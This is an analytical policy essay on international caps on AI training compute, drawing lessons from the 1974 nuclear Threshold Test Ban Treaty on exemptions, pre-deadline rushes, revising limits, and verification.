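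Inspectors of a training run would have much more information than observers at a nuclear explosion. They could review the code and data beforehand, examine copies of the model during training, and have the run paused if the model showed worrying abilities. Whether this would let them recognise a forbidden run depends on what the exemption allows.

An inspector who sampled the training data could probably distinguish a general language model from a driving model trained only on camera images, radar signals and records of steering. But some developers now want driving models that also understand language and everyday situations. Waymo built its research model EMMA on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. If an exemption for self-driving vehicles covered the training of a general model like Gemini, it would allow the kind of run that the cap is meant to stop.

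**Medical technology** is a broader category. A model that finds tumours in X-rays is easy to recognise as medical, but one that answers doctors' questions needs wide knowledge and fluent language. Google made one of the first of these, Med-PaLM, by adapting a general language model. Suppose a company asks to train a medical assistant with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on data that is 90 percent general text and 10 percent medical journals. The company may be sincere about its purpose, but it would still be training a general model with five times the permitted compute.

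A narrow medical purpose does not guarantee safety either. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA and released by the Arc Institute in 2025, may help researchers find the causes of disease. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data to reduce the risk of someone using it to design a pathogen. An inspector could easily confirm that Evo 2 is a biology model, but would need a biologist's help to judge whether it is dangerous.

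**Safety evaluations.** An exempt run can be identical to a forbidden one. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, testers may train it further on hacking tasks and see how good it becomes. Someone who wanted a better hacking tool would do the same. The two runs differ in what happens to the model afterwards, so an inspector would have to make sure that the testers deleted it or kept it secure.

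This exemption would not need to be large, however. If fine-tuning takes the usual 1 percent or so of pre-training compute, fine-tuning GPT-4 for a test would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is twice the draft's cap on post-training but well below its cap of 10^24 FLOP on new models. The authority could therefore allow such tests without letting anyone train a new model above the cap.

Scher and colleagues expect some projects to be "difficult to distinguish from restricted research", and suggest that American and Chinese auditors could work permanently inside the organisations running them. The draft presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits aims at superintelligence. A company that secretly trained an oversized weather model could not use the model's purpose as a defence, just as a country cannot exempt an explosion at its weapon test site by calling it civil. But the draft's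 presumption no longer applies once the authority grants an exemption, whereas the nuclear rule covers every explosion at such a site.

### The European exclusions

The EU AI Act excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research and development work on any model before the developer puts it on the market. Whether either exclusion applies depends on what the developer later does with the model. An inspector watching the training run could not tell, because a research model and a commercial one may use the same code, data and chips.

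This exemption for research makes sense in a law about products, since the company takes on the duties when it starts to sell the model. In a cap, it would leave almost nothing forbidden, because a company could train a model of any size, describe it as research, and use it internally for years. Scher and colleagues are worried about a danger that begins when a model exists, whether or not anyone sells it.

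The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, partly because national security remains the responsibility of the EU's member states. If a developer offers the same system for civilian use too, the Act applies. Again, the intended use would not be apparent from the training run, and foreign inspectors would have trouble getting into a military data centre.

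A treaty between rivals could hardly copy the European exclusion for military uses, because armed forces have some of the strongest reasons to exceed the cap. The 1974 treaty limited military nuclear tests, and its negotiators worried that civil projects might hide them. A training cap with that exclusion would restrict civil projects but not military ones.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no military exemption, but it gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and uses more automated monitoring there. A government that wanted to hide a training run would therefore have a reason to classify the data centre as sensitive.

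### One limit or a higher one for approved purposes?

The case for a single limit is that inspectors only have to establish how much compute a run used, without judging what the developer intends or how general the model will become. If medical models were allowed to exceed the cap, every developer would have a reason to call its model medical. The two powers would also bargain constantly over exemptions. Each would have to trust the other's largest exempt projects, and they might trade approvals. Washington might, for example, accept a doubtful Chinese run in return for approval of one of its own.

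Skills gained on an exempt project could also be used elsewhere. A team that trains a driving model with 10^25 FLOP gains experience in running thousands of chips together, which would be useful if the agreement collapsed. The draft reduces this risk by limiting exempt runs to approved training methods, but engineers would still get better at using those methods.

The first argument for a higher limit is that the cap would block useful models. The yield limit was higher than the yield of any explosion the civil nuclear programmes had carried out, but some beneficial models already use more compute than the proposed training cap allows. Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the approximation used earlier for language models, which is more than twice the cap. A single limit would prevent anyone from training a successor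 at the same scale, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI as a drawback of their plan, and the exemptions would reduce that loss.

AI models also differ from one another more than nuclear explosives do. A nuclear device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, but a model trained only on DNA cannot write software or plan a research programme. Treating such a model like a general-purpose one gives up benefits without always making anyone safer.

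Negotiators could try to avoid exemptions by raising the cap for everyone. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow Evo 2, but also a general model trained with three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.

A better compromise would base exemptions on something inspectors can check before training starts, as the nuclear negotiators did when they classified explosions by place. For AI, the best choice is probably the training data. An agreement might permit runs of up to 10^25 FLOP on data consisting only of DNA sequences, weather records or vehicle sensor readings, with no general text or computer code. Inspectors could sample the data and test copies of the model for abilities it should not have. Biology models would need a further check for dangerous uses. The rule would still not exempt medical assistants and driving models that depend on general language ability, because their usefulness comes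 from the broad training the cap is meant to limit.

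## What happens between the agreement and the day the limit applies?

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974, but it let both countries keep testing above 150 kt until 31 March 1976. Van der Vink and Paine say the 21-month gap was meant to allow time to finish the companion treaty on civil explosions. The weapons laboratories used the time better than the negotiators, who missed the deadline by two months. Brezhnev and Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, signed the companion treaty on 28 May 1976.

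### The last large tests

American laboratories tested prototypes of a new generation of missile warheads and bombs. Van der Vink and Paine put the prototypes' yields at two to seven times the coming limit, or roughly 300 to 1,050 kt. The United States was still setting off large devices in March 1976, the final month before the limit applied.

Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, testified in 1987 that these last large tests gave the laboratory the data to certify the B83 bomb and the MX and Trident II warheads. All three weapons have yields well above 150 kt. They entered service between 1983 and 1990, so the United States was still deploying weapons based on these tests more than a decade later. The Heritage Foundation treated the same fact as a drawback, complaining that the limit tied the MX and Trident II to older designs.

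Batzel added that "we normally assume that they [the Soviets] did similar high-yield tests". Later Russian figures partly support this. In a history of the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya, Khalturin and colleagues report that the 20 underground tests there before the start date averaged about 1,190 kt, and the 19 afterwards about 100 kt. By their numbering, four of the 20 took place between August 1975 and the start date, although one or two a year was normal. One of the four set off eight devices almost simultaneously.

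However, the two largest Soviet underground tests, of about 4,200 and 3,500 kt, took place in the autumn of 1973, before the talks on the treaty began. The number of Soviet tests also rose little. The Nuclear Weapon Archive counts 17 explosions in 1973, 21 in 1974, 19 in 1975 and 21 in 1976, including civil ones. Any Soviet rush was in the size of the explosions. The totals in *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests*, a table on atomicarchive.com, give an average of 204 kt per explosion for 1971 to 1975 and 37 kt for the next five years. Yields fell sharply, but these averages do not separate the 21 months from the years before.

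The evidence of a Soviet rush is clearer for the earlier Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere. While the three powers were negotiating it, the Soviet Union stopped digging most of its test tunnels on Novaya Zemlya. Khalturin and colleagues write that it put almost all the site's resources into finishing its atmospheric tests. It carried out 35 atmospheric tests there in the last five months of 1962, with a total yield of 132,700 kt.

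### Less restraint, but less suspicion

The delay weakened the treaty, since each side could run the tests it most wanted data from before the limit applied. But those tests also made each side less worried about small breaches afterwards. A secret 200 kt test might be valuable to a country that had never tested above 150 kt, but a country that had fired a 1,000 kt device a year earlier would learn much less from it.

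Van der Vink and Paine argue that each government assumed the other already had the data for its next generation of weapons, so errors in estimating the other's yields seemed less important. In July 1977 Philip Habib of the State Department told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States could not be certain that a Soviet test near the limit was below it. He still thought the evidence pointed to Soviet compliance over the previous 15 months, and urged the senators to approve the treaty.

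This reassurance did not last, and by the mid-1980s the American government was describing Soviet violations as "likely". Data from 1976 was presumably less useful by then, because designers on both sides were working on newer weapons that the last large tests had not covered.

### A training run leaves a finished product

The American laboratories needed seven to fourteen years to turn their last large tests into weapons in service. A training run produces the model itself, so its developer can use it the same day, run thousands of copies and keep using them for years after the limit applies.

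Developers can do a great deal of training even in a short gap between the agreement and the day the limit applies. The following figures are based on Scher and colleagues' assumptions that chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half the H100's maximum speed.

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | FLOP in 120 days | FLOP in 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
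| 1,000 | 12 days | 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 10^27 | 5.5 × 10^27 |

If the gap were as long as the one in the 1974 treaty, a company with 100,000 chips could train a model with eleven times the compute of Grok 4 and 5,500 times the proposed cap. Developers could also start before anyone signed, once they believed an agreement was coming. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects one to two years to pass before its agreement takes effect, and the largest runs could grow past 10^28 FLOP in that time.

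Developers would also have reason to hurry their research, because the institute would bar newer algorithms from monitored runs. A laboratory with a promising idea would try to finish and document it before the deadline. Better methods would make every permitted run more capable, so this rush might do more lasting damage than a few oversized models.

A rush to train large models before the limit applied would probably reassure rivals, as the rush of nuclear tests did. A country that already had a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would gain little from secretly training another with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so its rival could worry less about a breach of that size. But this reassurance would not justify the risk of the rush. Both nuclear powers already had weapons larger than the ones they were testing, whereas a last round of AI training could produce abilities that no earlier model had.

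The rush could also make the agreement harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues think that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on whether chips were training new models. If the rush produced a model that could do AI research well, inspectors would also have to find out what its copies were working on. Scher and colleagues are unsure how difficult that would be.

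The gap would also favour whichever country had more chips. Both nuclear powers could test large devices before 1976, but in AI the United States has a clear advantage in hardware, and a long delay would let it use that advantage to train large models before the limit applied. China would have good reason to insist on an early date.

### How drafts and laws treat existing models

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no article that limits training between signature and entry into force. General treaty law fills part of the gap, because the Vienna Convention of 1969 bars a country that has signed a treaty from defeating the treaty's object and purpose before ratifying it. That rule would probably cover a last attempt to build superintelligence, but whether it would cover an ordinary commercial run of 10^25 FLOP is less clear.

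The draft leaves existing models in use and caps only their further training, at 10^23 FLOP per run. A model counts as existing if it is finished before the agreement enters into force, so one completed the day before has the same protection as GPT-4.

The cap on further training is a fixed amount of compute, so it restricts large models more than small ones. A single run at the cap would add about 3 percent to the compute behind DeepSeek-V3 but only 0.02 percent to the compute behind Grok 4. A developer trying to beat the deadline would therefore have to finish both pre-training and reinforcement learning before it. The rule would also limit the value of an unfinished run. If a company had completed 5 × 10^25 FLOP of a planned 10^27 when the agreement took effect, the saved model would probably count as an existing model, and the company could continue training it only in runs of up to 10^23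 FLOP.

The draft's main transition period gives each country 120 days from entry into force to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips, move it into a declared facility and register it. Ideally, the country's intelligence agencies and police would already have started looking. The training cap applies from the first day, but for up to four months inspectors could not be sure that countries were observing it. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach ten times the cap in that time.

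An appendix to the draft reduces this risk by registering the largest clusters first. Clusters of 10,000 chips or more are due on day 1, those of 1,000 on day 10 and those of 100 on day 100. The two smaller sizes would be registered just before they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips could complete one in less than three hours, too soon for any schedule, but data centres of that size are the easiest to find. The appendix gives clusters of 16 chips until the second year, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the article itself. Scher and colleagues also warn that registering clusters in stages may give governments more chances to hide chips.

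Laws with trigger thresholds can allow more time. The EU AI Act applied its duties to new general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into line. The recent amendments apparently left the 2027 date unchanged. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late for the extra time, which suggests that a two-year delay in paperwork gave it little reason to hurry. Under a cap, missing the date by a few days could mean that a company was not allowed to have the model at all.

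California requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A model already in use needs no report until the developer substantially modifies it, which resembles the draft's approach to existing models.

### How could an agreement prevent a rush?

The simplest remedy is to apply the cap on the day of signature. Governments would still need time to pass laws that bind companies and to put inspectors in place. But the two leaders could promise to stop the largest runs immediately, much as the United States and the Soviet Union, after signing their treaty, promised to observe its 150 kt limit before ratification. Few data centres can carry out such runs, so each side could monitor the other's reasonably well from the start. The cap would still not cover the months of negotiation before signature.

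**A provisional freeze** could cover those months. Both governments would forbid runs larger than any so far, say 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while they negotiated the final number. The weakness is that a country or company can use the freeze to prepare for what it will do afterwards, as the Soviet Union did during the nuclear moratorium of 1958 to 1961. The Nuclear Weapon Archive counts 16 Soviet explosions in 1957, 34 in 1958, none in the next two years, then 59 in 1961 and 79 in 1962. According to Khalturin and colleagues, the Soviet Union spent part of the pause preparing a new area on Novaya Zemlya for atmospheric tests of up to about 100 megatons. In October 1961 it exploded the largest bomb in history there. AI companies could likewise spend a freeze building data centres and choosing training methods, so the real agreement would need to follow soon, on a fixed schedule.

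**A retroactive cut-off date** removes most of the reward for rushing to train large models before the limit takes effect. The agreement could cover every model trained after talks began, and require owners to delete any that exceeded the cap. This was impossible for nuclear tests in 1974, because the knowledge gained from a test cannot be erased. Deletion might work for models that only their developers hold, although inspectors could never be certain that a company had deleted every copy.

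The date would also give a developer who feared losing a model a reason to publish it, after which it could not be recalled. Governments would have to forbid the release of large new models from the same day. They would also need to know when each model was trained, and a company could falsify its records. One solution would be to name specific models, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships that each navy had to scrap. An AI agreement could instead list the models that may stay in use and close the list when the talks open. Any large model not on the list would then be illegal, whatever training date its owner claimed.

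**Limits on modifying old models** are the easiest of the four to accept, because no company loses anything it already has. But they do little to discourage a rush, since the developer keeps the model as it stood on the last day before the limit applies. They are also harder to enforce once a model is public, because anyone with a copy could train it further on a small, unregistered cluster, and the draft requires no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

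The strongest arrangement would combine a freeze from the opening of talks with a closed list of permitted models, and keep the limit on modification for models already public. Governments would have to restrain their companies before knowing whether the talks would succeed. In 1974 neither side accepted even a much smaller sacrifice, and each kept 21 months to finish its tests.

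## Can the number be changed after it is agreed?

The 150 kt limit has never changed, although the treaty gave both governments regular chances to change it. Article V sets a five-year term that renews automatically unless one side gives notice six months before it ends. During each term the two governments may consult and "introduce possible amendments". A new limit would presumably have needed ratification, which took sixteen years for the original treaty. The one large revision, in 1990, replaced the verification rules but kept the limit.

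The companion treaty on civil explosions left open whether a single explosion could exceed 150 kt. Under Article III, the parties would consider this "at an appropriate time to be agreed". Both civil programmes ended before either government needed to decide.

The yield limit could stay fixed because a kiloton does the same damage in any year and because interest in very large warheads was fading. It restrained actual tests for only about sixteen years, since the Soviet Union stopped all testing in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992. A limit on training compute would come under pressure to change much sooner, and from two sides.

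### Reasons to lower the figure and reasons to raise it

A limit intended to block a certain level of capability has to fall over time, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach that level. If the threshold is instead intended to catch only the leading models, it has to rise as the largest training runs keep growing.

Both kinds of limit in the table start at 10^25 FLOP. The table uses the rates given earlier, with the compute needed for a given capability falling threefold each year and the compute used at the frontier rising fivefold.

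| Years after the start | Limit that blocks the same capability (FLOP) | Threshold that keeps pace with the frontier (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^28 |

After two years the two figures differ by a factor of more than 200, so no single number can serve both purposes for long. If legislators write a number into law without explaining its purpose, their successors will have to argue about whether to raise or lower it.

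A cap that aims to prevent dangerous models belongs in the first column. Negotiators could write the reductions into the agreement in advance, but they would have to guess the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the required compute halves every 5 to 14 months. Over five years, the cap would have to fall about 4,100-fold at the faster rate and about 20-fold at the slower one.

### How many models will pass a fixed threshold?

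The second kind of pressure is easier to forecast. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that a median of 165 released models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median was 81 and the 90 percent range was 45 to 148.

They started with the world's total supply of AI compute. Historical data suggested that it was growing 6.3-fold a year, and a more detailed analysis of chip production and investment suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which gave a median of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

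Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, the shares followed a steady pattern relative to each year's largest model. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 percent of the total. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest run would take between 5 and 50 percent of each year's training compute. Their simulation drew models at random in each size range until it had used up that range's share, then counted the models above each threshold.

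The data came from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, so the median is probably too low. The forecast also differs from a count of the models that the EU AI Act will cover. Some of the forecast models will never go on sale in Europe, and the Act may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose models. But companies that modify existing models may also have duties under the Act.

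As of April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. Any count for late 2026 depends largely on outside estimates, and Anthropic's December disclosure suggests that some of these are too high. The error probably affects the count above 10^26 most. For example, correcting an estimate from 1.5 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^25 removes a model from that count but not from the count above 10^25.

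### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models from growing each year. It might, for instance, cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a median of 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this definition from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. A regulator could use this fairly steady number to plan its staffing.

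But a relative threshold depends on the developer that uses the most compute, which may not be the one with the most capable model. If Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP is the largest run, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. Anthropic's most efficient 2026 models might fall below it, even though some of them advanced the frontier. If another company then trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and no longer cover many older models, though they would be no safer than before.

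Developers would also have trouble knowing whether the rule covered them. The largest run may be secret, and a competitor could start a bigger one while a developer's own run was under way. A regulator could solve this by publishing a fixed figure each January, based on the largest run of the previous year.

It makes little sense to define a cap relative to the largest training run so far. If the cap were ten times that run, each developer that reached it would raise it for the next. If it were a tenth of that run, nobody could set a new record, so the cap would stay fixed.

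### Who can change the figure?

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. As Kumar and Manning note, the threshold can go up or down. The Commission must consider better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but also keep the threshold in line with "the state of the art". Better algorithms may call for a lower number, while keeping up with the state of the art may call for a higher one.

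The Commission can also correct individual cases without changing the threshold. It can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose one. An outdated threshold is therefore less harmful in Europe than it would be under a cap with no such exceptions.

California's procedure is slower. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them. Only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure.

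The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows much faster changes. The director-general of its technical authority can change the training limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs approval from the agreement's executive council. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

The director-general would have some evidence to work from, because inspectors would see the code of every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and the authority would evaluate the resulting models. If these models became more capable from one year to the next, better methods would probably be the reason. Governments that monitor only the largest runs would not get this warning.

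If the director-general lowered the cap in an emergency, the authority would probably need to register smaller clusters too. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100 chips needs two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but it could exceed a lowered cap of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. The draft allows emergency changes to the cluster size at which registration is required, under the same thirty-day rule.

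The weakness is that the old, more dangerous limit returns on day 31 if Washington and Beijing disagree, so the government that prefers it only has to wait. The draft could instead keep an emergency reduction in place until both governments vote to lift it. But that would give an international official the power to impose lasting costs on their industries, and they might refuse to sign.

### The dispute over 10^25

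Americans are already debating where to set a trigger threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the rules should apply "only" to companies that meet both the compute and the financial conditions. These companies would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and bring in independent evaluators. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic added that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, if dangerous models came to need less compute.

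A draft bill based on this framework reached the press in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices, and Cimino described it as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language.

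David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the bill's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP in an X post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that richer laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

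The figure in that comparison seems too high. The largest known run used about fifty times the proposed threshold. Four days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than ten times the threshold.

Sacks has a better point about cost. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so a run of 10^25 would cost about ten million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The compute threshold alone would therefore cover small companies, and only the financial condition excludes them. That condition may exclude fewer companies over time, because the $500 million revenue threshold rises only with inflation, and more companies will pass it each year if the AI market grows faster. An annual review could raise both thresholds, but startups have no guarantee that it will.

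A cap could not use the same financial condition. Exempting small companies from paperwork may be sensible because they are less likely to build the most dangerous models, but if one did train a model above a cap, its low revenue would not make the model any safer.

### When could a cap be relaxed?

Most proposals for a cap treat it as temporary, but few explain how it would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how a limit on training compute like the one in the Scher draft would end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, some weaker states have not, and no signatory can remotely switch off another's chips. Relaxing the agreement then means raising the number, probably in several steps.

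Finke reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out when a single country may leave. The 1974 treaty, which Finke's review did not include, has the usual clause allowing withdrawal after "extraordinary events", but it was also to last until an agreement to end all underground weapon tests replaced it. That offers little guidance for AI, because it describes how to replace a cap with something stricter.

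He grades seven approaches on four criteria: whether the condition reflects a real fall in risk (accuracy), whether everyone can agree that a party has met it (verifiability), how much freedom it leaves governments, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the cap | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
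| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

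Finke ranks accuracy first, which favours progress in preparedness, but nobody yet agrees on how to measure that progress. A council of experts might judge whether the danger has fallen, but governments may weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by its view. A narrower test could require that hired attackers fail to make a model produce harmful output, though a model could pass and still be dangerous in other ways. An absence of incidents is easier to check, but it gives little evidence about larger models that nobody has been allowed to build, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.

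Finke's recommendation combines several of these approaches. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the other parties would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

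The five-year limit favours any government that wants to resume development, because it can reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke also recognises that developers who expect a fixed end date can spend the time preparing for it.

Better algorithms and data would keep improving AI under the cap, as Finke notes, so the cap would in effect loosen from the first day without a vote. If algorithms improved threefold a year, after five years a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow models that would take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods. The research bans in the Scher draft would slow this, but Finke's proposal for relaxing the cap still needs a matching procedure for tightening it.

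### Growing compute leaves less time to respond

An agreement can also become less secure even if the number and the models stay the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it needs twelve months to catch up instead of six.

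During the pause neither country improves its models, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. More chips bring diminishing returns, so each country's capacity for research doubles only once a year. A follower that starts cheating on the first day catches up with the paused leader in 12 months. It needs 8.6 months if it waits a year before cheating, and 5.7 months if it waits two years.

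The leader has to discover the cheating within that time. Gan gives each outcome an illustrative value: 2.5 for a country when both show restraint, 3.2 when it cheats successfully, and 1.0 when both race openly. A cheat who is caught in time falls back to the open race. Cheating is not worthwhile if

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

where p is the chance of being caught in time. This requires p to be at least 32 percent. If inspectors would uncover cheating at an average rate of m discoveries a month, and the follower needs w months to catch up, then

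p = 1 − e^(−mw)

so m × w must be at least 0.383. Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from restraint over racing, so m can be at most 0.056. The follower must therefore need at least 6.9 months to catch up. Its catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause, and afterwards the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

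Two changes to the agreement would each extend this period. If the agreement also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors could verify this, cooperation would be less risky and more valuable to both sides, and the limit would move to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would by itself move the limit to month 31.8. Doubling that cost would make the agreement unworkable from the start.

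These dates are examples, since no evidence determines how much a government values survival or control. Gan warns against reading them as estimates of how long a treaty would last. If the leader needed two months to restart its own programme, the 18.9 months would shrink to 10.9. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive, even though the leader still reaches the final milestone first in the same simulation. A 32 percent chance of being caught is only enough to make cheating unattractive, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

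Whatever these values are, a country that breaks the agreement later can do so faster as long as the number of chips keeps growing. The Scher draft would have this problem because it would track new chips but let factories keep making them under supervision. Limiting the total number of chips would slow this trend, but lowering the cap on each training run would not.

The yield limit was not under the same time pressure. Designers needed years to turn test data into a deployed weapon, and more test equipment would not have shortened that time much. On Gan's figures, even the longest of the three periods ends more than two years before Finke's five-year term. Governments that followed Finke's plan would have to improve their monitoring or limit their chips well before they had settled the conditions for raising the cap.

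## Is a numerical cap harder to verify than a ban?

To enforce a ban on nuclear tests, a government has to detect seismic events and identify which ones are nuclear explosions. To enforce a yield limit, it must also estimate how large each explosion was. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a 1988 conference paper from Columbia University, describes detection and identification as easy for the 150 kt limit, but yield estimation as "remarkably contentious".

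Whether a cap is harder to verify than a ban depends on how low the cap is, for AI training as well as for nuclear tests. A cap on yield adds a step, because verifiers must estimate the size of an explosion as well as detect it. But a complete ban also covers the smallest explosions, which are the hardest to detect and identify.

### From a tremor to a yield

By the 1980s seismologists could detect very small tests from abroad. Their instruments were so sensitive that the main obstacle was background noise from wind, ocean waves and traffic. In July 1985 seismometers in Norway recorded a 0.25 kt Soviet test from 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times stronger than the noise. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that stations outside the Soviet Union could detect explosions below 1 kt anywhere in the country unless the tester muffled them.

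Seismologists identified nuclear tests mostly by ruling out other causes. Over 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep for a nuclear explosion or in an implausible place. For the rest, seismologists compared the seismic waves. An explosion pushes outward on the rock equally in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of crust slip past each other, which shakes the ground from side to side.

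Blasts in mines and quarries were more troublesome, because they push outward too. Mining companies usually set off a large blast as a series of charges about 0.2 seconds apart, which can leave a recognisable pattern in the signal. Industrial blasts of 1 to 10 kt also happened less than once a year.

To estimate a yield, seismologists measured the size of a particular wave, corrected it for distance, and converted the result into kilotons by comparing it with explosions of known yield. The conversion depends on the rock, and disagreement about it led to the American accusations of Soviet cheating. Hydrodynamic measurement avoids much of this problem, but it requires burying a cable beside the device before the test, so it cannot detect a secret one.

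### Where a cap is hard to check and where a ban is

A country could try to cheat by firing its device in a large underground cavity. The explosion's force would spread over the cavity wall and might not be strong enough to crack the rock, so the waves reaching distant stations would be much weaker. This technique, called decoupling, could reduce the signal about 70-fold at low frequencies but only 7- to 10-fold at high ones. In 1974 Lodal allowed for decoupled tests of up to 50 kt. By 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment put the practical limit at 10 kt, because nobody could secretly build a cavity big and strong enough for a larger explosion.

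The Office sorted the problem into four levels. The first three are ranges of yield, and the fourth is a complete ban, which includes all of them.

| Yield | Monitoring in 1988 | Under a 150 kt cap | Under a complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 kt | Stations outside the country are enough for high confidence | Estimating yields near 150 kt is the hard part | Easy to enforce |
| Between 1–2 and 10 kt | Needs stations inside the country and rules for large industrial blasts | Tests of this size are legal | Hard to enforce |
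| Below 1–2 kt | No proven way to identify muffled tests | Tests of this size are legal | Hardest to enforce |

A muffled 5 kt test would violate a complete ban and might go undetected. Under the 150 kt cap, neither country had a reason to muffle a 5 kt test, because it could conduct one openly at its test site. The cap made detection and identification easy by allowing the tests that were hardest to find.

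A very low cap would have combined the difficulties of a cap and a ban. Small explosions are harder to detect, and their yields are also harder to estimate because they do not always pass their energy efficiently into the surrounding rock. Most experts thought a good seismic network inside the Soviet Union could monitor a limit of about 5 kt, but individual opinions ranged from 1 to 10 kt.

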